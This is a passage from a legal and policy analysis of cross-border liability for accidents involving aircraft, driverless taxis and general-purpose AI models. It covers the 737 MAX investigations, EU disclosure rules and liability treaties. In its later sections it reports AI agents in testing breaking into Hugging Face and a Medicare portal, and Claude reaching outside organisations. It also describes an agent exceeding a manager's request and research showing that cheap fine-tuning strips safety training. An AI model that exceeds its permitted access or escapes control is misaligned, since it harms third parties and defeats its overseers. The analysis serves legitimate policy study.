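Ethiopia led the investigation and sent the flight recorders to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, rather than to the United States, where the aircraft had been designed and approved. Annex 13 lets a country use another's laboratory.

Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. The report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023), gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a wrong sensor reading. The report also listed MCAS's dependence on one sensor as a contributing factor. The chief investigator, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report* (2022).

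The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States and represented the country in the Ethiopian investigation, agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down. But it thought the report ignored how the pilots had responded and how the airline had prepared them. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB said good management of the emergency "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The BEA also criticised the report. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), neither agency disputed Boeing's role, but both considered pilot error a critical contributing factor.

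They also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian report attributed the failure to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft was new, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

Ethiopia did not include the NTSB's comments in its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. According to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy also complained that Ethiopia had not let the agency review the final version. She called this "unprecedented" and a breach of ICAO's rules. The NTSB could do little except make its objections public.

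Each government had a reason to favour one explanation, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States had approved Boeing's design. The BEA's view deserves some weight because France, where Boeing's main competitor Airbus has its headquarters, had less reason to protect Boeing.

### Compensation and the criminal case

In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims. The families gave up claims for punitive damages, and Boeing agreed not to challenge Illinois as the venue for their lawsuits. Foreign families thus avoided a dispute over which country's courts should hear their cases, which the Scottish families had lost in *Piper*.

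Most families settled for undisclosed amounts, but some went to trial over how much Boeing should pay. BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury awarded US$49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August, another jury awarded US$29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born engineer with the UN World Food Programme. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Ryan's widow heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

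According to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*, subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are pursuing their own lawsuit against Boeing in Washington State, alleging that it overstated how safe the aircraft was to persuade them to buy it. O could bring a similar claim if D had exaggerated its tests.

The criminal case produced no conviction. In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training the MAX required. The department agreed to defer the prosecution if Boeing met certain conditions, but decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken them. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that agreement in December 2024, and the department later took a different approach, according to a post on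 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) by a lawyer for some of the families.

In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if it paid US$1.1 billion and took remedial measures, and O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. The families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but on 31 March the Fifth Circuit (2026) decided that the department had not violated their rights. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

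### How much of the fault was Boeing's?

Boeing seems to bear by far the largest share of responsibility. The same MCAS design contributed to both crashes, and the main correction was to change it. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and can no longer overpower the pilots. Three crews encountered the fault on ordinary flights, and the only one that landed safely had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are a tiny sample, but pilots should not need unusual skill or luck to survive the failure of one sensor.

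The airlines and others still shared responsibility. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the miscalibrated sensor, gaps in the maintenance records and the crew's response. Lion Air could have prevented the crash by grounding the aircraft after the previous flight. Ethiopian Airlines had received Boeing's instructions, so the NTSB had good reason to ask how well the airline had prepared its pilots. But Boeing and the FAA had decided that a short set of instructions was enough.

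Boeing's admission of 100% responsibility settles who compensates the families, but others may also have been able to prevent the crash. An investigator can list nine causes without ranking them, while a court has to use those causes to decide who owes how much.

### Which records would explain an AI accident?

Airliners carry flight recorders, which must survive a crash and store certain kinds of data. The records of an AI accident may be spread across several companies, and perhaps nobody has a complete set.

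| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, radar and other sensor data | What the taxi could detect, and when | O has the car, but perhaps only D can decode the files |
| Software version and update history | Which code was driving | D |
| History of the settings | When O narrowed the passing gap, and by how much | O, and probably D |
| Maintenance records | Whether anyone had cleaned the sensors | O |
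| Remote-assistance recordings | What a helper saw and approved, and any delay in the connection | Whichever company employs the helper |
| Training and test records | Whether D had tested the software with half-hidden pedestrians | D, in A |

Investigators can easily overlook remote assistance because nothing at the scene shows that it took place. Annex 13's rules apply to some remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026. They give investigators access to the aircraft, the remote pilot's station and the data link, including the station's and link's recordings. Investigators of driverless taxis would need the same access.

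For a hosted system, the developer has most of the records of how the system responded. If the developer has retired the version of the model involved, testing it again may be impossible. With open weights, the operator has the model file and can run it again, but the original developer still has the training records.

Repeating the event is often the best way to explain it. Suppose investigators rebuild the scene in D's simulator and run 1,000 slightly different versions of it for each combination of software and passing gap. They count these collisions:

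| | Factory gap | Narrower gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10 | 40 |
| Updated software | 30 | 400 |

The narrower gap alone adds 30 collisions to the original 10, and the update alone adds 20. If the two changes did not interact, the investigators would expect about 60 collisions with both. The other 340 come from the combination. This would explain the accident fairly well but not settle whether D or O should have tested the two changes together.

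The result would also depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians moved. Since D built the simulator, investigators should choose the scenes themselves and check some of the results on a closed track.

### Who has to keep the records?

Dubai requires operators to keep electronic records of each vehicle's movements, maintenance, repairs, faults and accidents. Bracewell reports that nobody may alter or delete these records without approval from the RTA, the transport regulator. The rule is sensible because an operator has the most reason to tamper with a record just after an accident. But the list does not mention D's training and test records, and the RTA would struggle to check what D deletes in another country.

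The AI Act requires developers and operators of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That may be too short for an injured person. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, victims have three years to start a claim, counting from when they knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. A company could lawfully delete a log long before those three years end, unless another law or a court order required the company to keep it.

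The AI Act also requires the developer to investigate a serious incident. Before informing the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Authorities can demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code. This arrangement is still weaker than Annex 13's independent investigators, because the company that may have caused the accident carries out the initial investigation.

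Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes an approach closer to aviation's. It provides for government inspectors who investigate accidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability.

### What can a court order D to disclose?

A safety investigation may never give the pedestrian the records needed for a lawsuit. If B is in the EU, the pedestrian can use Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive. The procedure has several stages:

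1. The pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A police report and O's count of near misses might be sufficient.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can protect them, for example by letting only named experts read it.
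4. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, as long as the cost and effort are proportionate. D could not simply deliver two million lines of unlabelled data.
5. If the defendant fails to disclose what it should, the directive's presumption of a defect applies.

Defendants can also ask for evidence. If D shows why it needs the information, the court could order the pedestrian to disclose phone records that might show they were on a call when the accident happened.

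The importer I and the representative R may not have D's test records, so if the pedestrian sues only them, they can answer that they have disclosed everything they have. Suing D as well would let the disclosure order cover D's records, even if the pedestrian expects to collect damages from I.

Article 9 also does not apply to O unless O is a defendant under the directive, for instance because it substantially modified the taxis. Otherwise, the pedestrian would have to use B's ordinary court rules to get O's logs.

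### Trade secrets and records that cannot leave a country

D has a legitimate interest in keeping its source code from competitors, and O might buy its next taxis from one of them. But the pedestrian probably doesn't need the code. The results of D's tests with half-hidden pedestrians, the range of gaps it tested and its internal reports about the update would be more useful and easier to understand. A narrow request is also harder to reject as disproportionate.

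National limits on sending data abroad may be a greater obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese developer sued in Munich might therefore be willing to disclose its test records but not allowed to. Under the EU's GDPR, too, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, including street video that shows faces and number plates.

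The directive does not expressly address cases where A's law forbids disclosure. D could argue that records it cannot lawfully send are not at its disposal, so the court should not presume a defect. If courts accepted this argument, a foreign developer could avoid the presumption by keeping its records in a country with strict export rules. A court might reasonably expect D to at least apply for permission to send the records.

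Some countries make it easier to obtain evidence for a lawsuit abroad. American law lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide documents for use in a foreign court. If D were in California, the pedestrian could ask a federal court there for D's records while suing in B.

### Investigating the accident with O's taxi

The police in B would probably investigate the accident first, and they would be looking for somebody to prosecute, which would give O's staff and D's engineers a reason to say little. If B also had safety investigators like Britain's planned inspectors, those investigators could ask the same people what went wrong without trying to establish blame.

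The evidence needs protection before any of this begins. O should take the taxi out of service that evening and disconnect it from D's updates, because an update could overwrite the version that was driving. Someone independent should copy the sensor data and the settings. D should keep the old and updated software and the simulator that can run them. O could have required this in its contract and had a neutral company in B hold a copy of every version.

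B's investigators would then need D's test records. If Annex 13 covered taxis, A would have to provide the relevant information it had, and D's engineers could join the investigation under A's representative. Without such a rule, B can ask D to cooperate and threaten its permit if it refuses.

The dispute between the two companies may help the pedestrian obtain evidence. O will want to show that near misses rose sharply after D's update, and D will want to show exactly when O narrowed the gap, so each has a reason to produce evidence that the other would prefer to keep private. The pedestrian could lose this help if D and O settle confidentially, so the pedestrian's lawyer should ask for both sets of records early.

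## Who answers when the operator adapts a general-purpose AI model?

D designed its software to drive taxis, so an investigator can compare O's changes with a known purpose and a set of tests. The investigator has much less to compare with when an operator adapts a general-purpose AI model, because customers can use the same model to summarise contracts, write code or advise a nurse, and its developer may never learn how they use it.

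Suppose O wants its taxis to need less human help. When a van blocks the road, a taxi sends pictures to O's control room, where somebody decides whether the taxi may drive around the van. O downloads an open-weight, general-purpose model from G, a developer in country A. O fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its staff's past decisions and lets it handle most requests by itself. A few weeks later, the model directs a taxi to pass a van, and the taxi hits a pedestrian.

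G has no contract with O beyond a standard licence and may not know that O exists.

### Why the earlier rules fit badly

Device law and Article 25 of the AI Act both start with an intended purpose that somebody has assessed. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so modifications have no baseline to be measured against. The Act mostly deals with this based on the new use, as when a company turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

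CERRE's harder cases involve people who never set out to build such a tool. A company buys a general assistant for all its employees. Its personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. At a university, teachers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. If these uses made the company and the university providers of high-risk systems, a great many ordinary offices would be providers too. Otherwise, somebody could miss out on an interview because of a misleading summary from an assistant that nobody tested for that task.

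If G releases its model's weights openly, it cannot recall or update the copies that others have downloaded. Even if O heard of a corrected model, installing it would replace the version O had adapted, so O would have to repeat its fine-tuning and test the result again.

### The one-third test

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a criterion based on computing power. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also concern only the AI Act, so they do not determine who compensates a victim.

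In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

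A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model times the number of tokens (small units of text or image) in its training data. Suppose G trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. O fine-tunes it on 20,000 past requests for help, each about 2,500 tokens long, for a total of about 50 million tokens.

| | Arithmetic operations |
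|---|---|
| G's original training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fixed threshold, if O cannot know or estimate G's figure | about 3.3 × 10²² |
| O's fine-tuning | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

O would need about 67,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold, using 1.3 billion past requests instead of 20,000. O is also far below the fixed threshold, but that is only one-sixtieth of the one-third threshold. A company that knows less about the original model could therefore become a provider after a much smaller change.

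The Commission prefers a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. It accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but expects more will as companies spend more on adapting models.

### How a small change can matter

O's fine-tuning could still change the model's safety-relevant behavior a lot. O's staff approved nearly all the past requests, often after checking live video that O did not save. The model learns from the saved pictures that the answer is usually yes. Suppose O shows both versions 1,000 scenes in which a van hides part of the pavement. G's original model refers 300 to a person, and O's version refers only 40.

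In 2023, Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than US$0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safety training, though less. The model is old now, but the experiment shows why the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification affects safety.

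CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risk includes some that need no training, such as new instructions to the model, access to more tools, and different filters or safety thresholds. The one-third test could never detect these changes because they use no computing power for training.

In the Commission's defence, the test mainly determines who must document a model and explain what data it was trained on. It would be wasteful to demand this from every company that fine-tunes a chatbot to match its writing style. The number is also only an indicator, so the Commission could perhaps treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The test is hardest to defend for the most capable models, because somebody might remove their safeguards with very little training, without taking on any duty to assess systemic risk.

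### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has limited duties. It must document its own modification but not the original training, which it probably could not document. It must also publish a summary of the data it added and have a copyright policy for those data. If it is outside the EU, it generally needs a representative there.

If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties. The modifier must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

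O stays below the threshold, so it has no duties as a model provider. But it has also built a system around the model, and would normally be that system's provider. If country B applied the AI Act's high-risk rules to taxis, O would have to show that the system was safe, however little it had changed the model.

It may be less clear who modified a hosted model. O might upload its 20,000 examples to a developer's website, and the developer's computers would do the training. The European Commission suggests that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. That would favour treating the developer as the one who modified the model. The developer could also examine the examples, test the result and refuse to run it.

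### When a model reaches Europe through another company

The AI Act can apply to a developer that sells nothing in Europe. Suppose G supplies its model to a Canadian company that uses it to build a hiring tool and sells the tool in Spain. Under the guidelines, G has then placed its model on the EU market and is the model's provider.

G can avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the Canadian company sells its tool in Spain anyway, it counts as the provider of both the model and the tool. This is fair in that the company ignored the restriction. But the company may be unable to describe how G trained the model, so European users would get a model that nobody had properly documented.

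### What open-source developers are excused from

A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to appoint a representative in the EU, prepare technical documentation for the authorities, or give information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

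The European Commission interprets "open-source" fairly strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. The developer can still forbid particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out certain users.

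The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models. This is half convincing. O can test G's weights as often as it likes without asking permission, but the weights do not show which tests G ran or which the model failed, and O has no right under these rules to ask. An operator that modifies a high-risk system under Article 25 can usually ask the system's original provider for that information.

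### What the licence disclaims

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard text that programmers have used for decades. The licence provides the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", and disclaims the authors' liability for any claim or damages, whether in contract or in tort.

If G used this licence, O would find it very hard to recover anything from G, because O paid nothing and G made no promises. A hospital that downloads such a model and an American company that builds a product on a Chinese model are in the same position.

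The disclaimer does not bind the pedestrian, but the Product Liability Directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software might protect G. If G sells a hosted version of the same model, the pedestrian could argue that the free release is part of G's business. G would answer that it earned nothing from O's download.

Even if the pedestrian won that argument, G could defend itself as a component maker by proving that the defect came from the design of O's system. The comparison of 300 referrals with 40 would help G prove this. The pedestrian would have a much easier claim against O, because a company that develops a product for its own use can also be liable as a manufacturer under the directive.

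The following table assumes an open-weight model without systemic risk, and a separate company that adapts it and sells the result in the EU.

| Party | Duties under the AI Act | Claims by an injured person | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Product liability, if the release was commercial and the model made the product defective | It can publish a correction but cannot install it |
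| Company that adapts it | None for the model after a small modification; a provider's duties if the resulting system is high-risk | Product liability as the manufacturer, and negligence | Its own version, and any copies it hosts or can update |
| Operator that uses the result | An operator's duties if the system is high-risk | Negligence, or strict liability where the law imposes it on operators | Settings, supervision and whether to keep using it |

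O both adapts and operates the model, so most of these duties and claims fall on it. There may also be no importer or representative to claim from, because O downloaded the model directly from another country and G did not need a representative.

### When an agent enters a high-risk use by itself

In all these cases, somebody chose what to use the model for, but an AI agent can make that choice by itself during a task. CERRE describes a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and the ability to use outside tools. A customer connects it to all its own internal systems, and the agent then does something that the AI Act treats as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that purpose.

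For example, a warehouse manager asks an agent to reduce next month's overtime. The agent reads three years of attendance records, works out which employees are often late on Mondays and gives them fewer shifts. This is a high-risk use under the Act because it allocates work according to people's individual behavior, even though the manager asked only for less overtime and the developer sold a general assistant.

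CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this because it assumes that somebody deliberately changed the system's purpose. CERRE asks the AI Office for guidance but does not propose an answer. In this example, the employer seems more accountable than the developer because it gave the agent access to the personnel records and could have required a manager to approve any new rota. The developer would bear more responsibility if it had advertised the agent as safe to connect to everything, or had given customers no way to limit what the agent could do.

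A more practical duty for the employer would be to decide in advance which records an agent may use and which actions it may take, and to log what the agent does. It makes little sense to fault the employer afterwards for not carrying out a conformity assessment for a use it did not know about.

An operator probably can't escape a negligence claim by arguing that its agent was unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After several published incidents, a company should expect that an agent may exceed its instructions. In a Canadian case the paper cites, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

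Blycha and colleagues are more cautious about making whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, arguing that companies would avoid using agents if they had no good way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. This would help victims identify whom to sue, but an unregistered agent could cause the same harm.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

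The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was running them in its own tests, so no operator in another company or country had adapted them. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

Other victims were abroad. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about this for months. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Here too, an agent on an apparently harmless task did something nobody seems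 to have chosen. Australia had no local operator, importer or representative to question about it.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states for answers from the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

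Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, restore money that people lost and impose penalties of US$2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

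A separate lawsuit could matter more for operators. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

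If the taxi accident had happened in California, neither G nor O could use that defence. But the pedestrian would still have to prove a claim against one of them, and G could still argue that O's fine-tuning caused the accident.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In October 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

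As of 4 December, the European Commission had only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had asked, among other things, whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

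Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real-world conditions". The agents did end up in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's own guidelines may give it a better argument. Under them, everything a provider develops from one large initial training run counts as the same model, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess that model's risks throughout its life. This duty could also cover the tests if the agents ran on a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, but the exemption would be a stronger defence if they ran on an entirely new model. California's complaint mentions only "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models,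 which could mean either.

### Should liability follow the layer that failed?

One idea for dividing responsibility is to hold liable whoever controlled the layer of the system that failed. CERRE does not propose this, but its list of possible modifications suggests what the layers might be. In O's case, they would look like this:

- the model, which G trained and O fine-tuned
- the surrounding system, in which O chose the instructions and the pictures the model receives
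- the safeguards, such as a rule that a person must decide whenever the view is blocked
- the organisation, including how many staff O has in its control room and what they check.

This approach is attractive because the party that can correct a fault would also pay for it. A developer would not have to pay for harm caused by a customer removing a filter, and a customer would not have to pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect. The approach would also suit open-weight models, since the developer loses control of each copy once somebody downloads it.

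But a victim would have to find out which layer had failed before knowing whom to sue, and the companies own the records that could show this. The layers also affect each other. In the simulation of the original accident, most collisions happened only when O's narrower gap was combined with D's update, so blaming one layer would be misleading. Companies might also arrange their contracts so that the riskiest layer belonged to a small firm with no money.

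The idea is easiest to apply to the Hugging Face case but adds the least there, because OpenAI controlled every layer. It built the models, ran the tests and was responsible for monitoring them.

Liability by layer would probably work better for sharing the cost among companies than for deciding who compensates a victim. The pedestrian could collect the full amount from O, and O could then try to show that the fault lay in G's model. O would probably fail in this example, because its own fine-tuning made the model refer fewer scenes to a person, and it could have found this out by testing the two versions before it used the new one in its taxis.

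## Could states agree on who is responsible, as they do in aviation?

Countries A and B could have agreed on some of these questions before the first taxi arrived. But an agreement modelled on Article 83 bis, which lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer safety duties to the country where the airline is based, would change almost nothing for the taxis. They are registered in B and O is based there, so B already has both sets of duties.

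B lacks the help it would get from the State of Design if the product were an aircraft. No treaty requires A to approve driving software or order corrections to it. If D sells only abroad, A's authority may never have examined the software.

### What an aviation-style agreement depends on

Two governments can divide duties in this way only if they can identify what the agreement covers and rely on each other's certificates.

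| What aviation has | Driverless taxis | AI medical devices | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register that ties each aircraft to one country | For the car, but not for the software version in it | Identification numbers, but no nationality | None, and nobody can count the copies |
| A certificate that other countries recognise | For some vehicle parts and systems, but rarely for a driverless service | Mostly separate approval in each large market | None |
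| An identified operator | Yes, where the service needs a permit | Usually the hospital | Often unknown |
| A competent authority on each side | Usually in B, but not always in A | In most large markets | In the EU, but in few other places |
| Notice to third countries | No general system | Some, through the regulators' forum | None |

Such an agreement needs detailed records, as ICAO's register shows. Vaugeois describes its online platform, where one government enters the aircraft and the duties it is transferring, the other approves the entry, and anyone can then search for the aircraft. The platform holds more than 5,500 registrations of aviation agreements of all kinds. A register of taxis would also have to include the software version and local settings, because D's update changed how the cars drove without changing their number plates. D's systems would probably have to submit these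 entries automatically, since no official could keep up by hand.

Certificates are a harder problem. Under a United Nations agreement of 1958, many countries accept each other's approvals of vehicle parts and systems, but the United States and China, where most driverless taxis come from, do not belong to it. Permission to carry passengers without a driver is also local, so WeRide's permit in Abu Dhabi did not allow it to drive in Madrid.

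Medical devices come closest to aviation, because most large markets already have a regulator that examines the maker's evidence. An agreement could build on that if one regulator accepted part of another's assessment. Open-weight models fail almost every test. A and B could not agree on who supervises each copy, because neither would know where the copies were. They could still agree on duties for the developer, such as publishing test results and warning of known faults, or for operators that B can identify.

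### What A and B would have to agree on

For the taxis, an agreement might look like this in outline:

1. **Coverage.** An annex lists the 200 taxis, the software version in each and the area where they may drive. D updates it with every release.
2. **Approval.** A's authority assesses D's software at both ends of the range of every setting on O's panel. B accepts those results but decides for itself whether the taxis suit its streets.
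3. **Changes.** O stays within the assessed range unless D and B's authority approve something else. D gives two weeks' notice of ordinary updates and can send urgent ones at once.
4. **Stopping the taxis.** B can suspend the service without asking A. A can order D to correct a defect in every fleet, and must tell B the same day.
5. **Accidents.** B tells A within two days, and A tells every other country that uses the software. B leads the investigation, and A makes D produce its records.
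6. **Payment.** O's insurer pays the victim. D carries insurance that is valid in B and accepts the jurisdiction of B's courts, and A's courts enforce their judgments.
7. **Separation.** If either government ends the agreement, D keeps supplying safety corrections for a year, so that O has time to replace the taxis or find somebody else to maintain them.

The two regulators could probably settle most of the first five points themselves, although A might need a new law to make D produce its records. The sixth point binds A's courts, so it would need a treaty or legislation. B could achieve part of it alone by granting D a permit only if D carries insurance and accepts the jurisdiction of B's courts.

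The last point comes from Russia and Bermuda, whose agreement provided no good solution when sanctions cut off inspectors and safety data. A promise to keep sending corrections might also fail in a war, but it could hold during a trade dispute.

A would be paying to assess software for roads it does not govern, so it needs a reason to sign. If D's taxis also run in A, accident reports from B help protect A's residents. D would also benefit, because B would accept its test results instead of repeating the tests. Signatures would be most useful from countries whose developers sell only abroad, but those countries have the least reason to sign.

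### Treaties that settle who pays

An agreement like this assumes that O, D and their insurers can cover the loss. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects cross-border harm from AI to become more frequent and more severe, and looks to fields such as nuclear power and vaccination for ways to compensate victims. Space and shipping offer two more models.

| Treaties | Who pays | Money available for one accident | Equivalent in the taxi case |
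|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions | The plant's operator, then its government, then the member governments together | At least €1.5 billion | O, then B, then other member countries |
| Space Liability Convention | The launching state | No limit | A |
| Oil pollution conventions | The ship's owner, then a fund paid for by companies that receive oil | About US$275 million, or US$1 billion in countries that joined a supplementary fund | O, then a fund paid for by taxi companies |

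**Nuclear plants.** Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant must compensate victims without proof of fault, and victims normally cannot claim from anyone else. Tran gives the current layers of compensation as at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states jointly. Claims go to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened, and the other member states must enforce the judgment. Similar rules for AI would remove most of the pedestrian's difficulties with suing abroad.

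The nuclear conventions have hardly been tested. The Soviet Union did not belong to any of them when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, nor did Japan when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011. Compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the sum in the table. Tran also notes that until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that belonged to either the Paris Convention or the separate Vienna Convention of 1963 did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other.

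This model would work for AI only if operators could afford the insurance. Reactor operators are usually large utilities, but Tran points out that an AI system's operator may be a start-up in a poorer country. The larger drawback is that the conventions protect suppliers. A plant's operator can generally recover money from the company that built the reactor only if their contract provides for it or somebody caused the damage on purpose. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that this put efficiency ahead of justice. With the same protection, D would have little financial reason to test its update against O's settings. It would be better to copy the single defendant and single court but let O recover D's share from D.

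A treaty for AI would also have to specify what happens after a cyberattack on the fleet when nobody can tell whether criminals or a foreign army carried it out. Article 9 of the Paris Convention excuses an operator for damage directly due to armed conflict or civil war, but not for terrorism. Tran writes that the convention does not excuse an operator even for armed conflict, which seems to be a mistake. The 2004 amendments removed the exemption for grave natural disasters but left these rules on armed conflict and terrorism in place.

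The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state pay for damage caused by a satellite or other space object, even if a private company launched it. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. For damage on the ground, it must pay even if no one proves it was at fault. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Canada's claim is the best known under the convention and perhaps the only formal one.

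If the same rule covered AI, A would have to pay for D's faults, which would give it a strong reason to supervise D. Governments that license private launches often require insurance because they know they may have to pay for any damage. But nobody could examine every software update the way a government can examine every rocket before launch. The countries would also have to agree on which of them had "launched" a model that one company trained in A on computers in C and another company adapted in B.

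The pedestrian would also need B's government to bring the claim, because only states can claim under the convention. A foreign ministry might do this after a disaster that injured thousands, but it is unlikely to start a diplomatic dispute over one person's broken leg.

When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays first, without proof of fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. The owner must carry insurance unless the ship's cargo is small. If the owner's payment doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays more. Companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in the member countries finance the fund, so the industry that benefits from the shipments helps pay for the damage.

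The oil funds have by far the best record of the three, and have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978. Their weakness is the limit on compensation. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available for all the victims, but Spanish courts later put the losses at well over €1 billion. Governments agreed on the supplementary fund in 2003.

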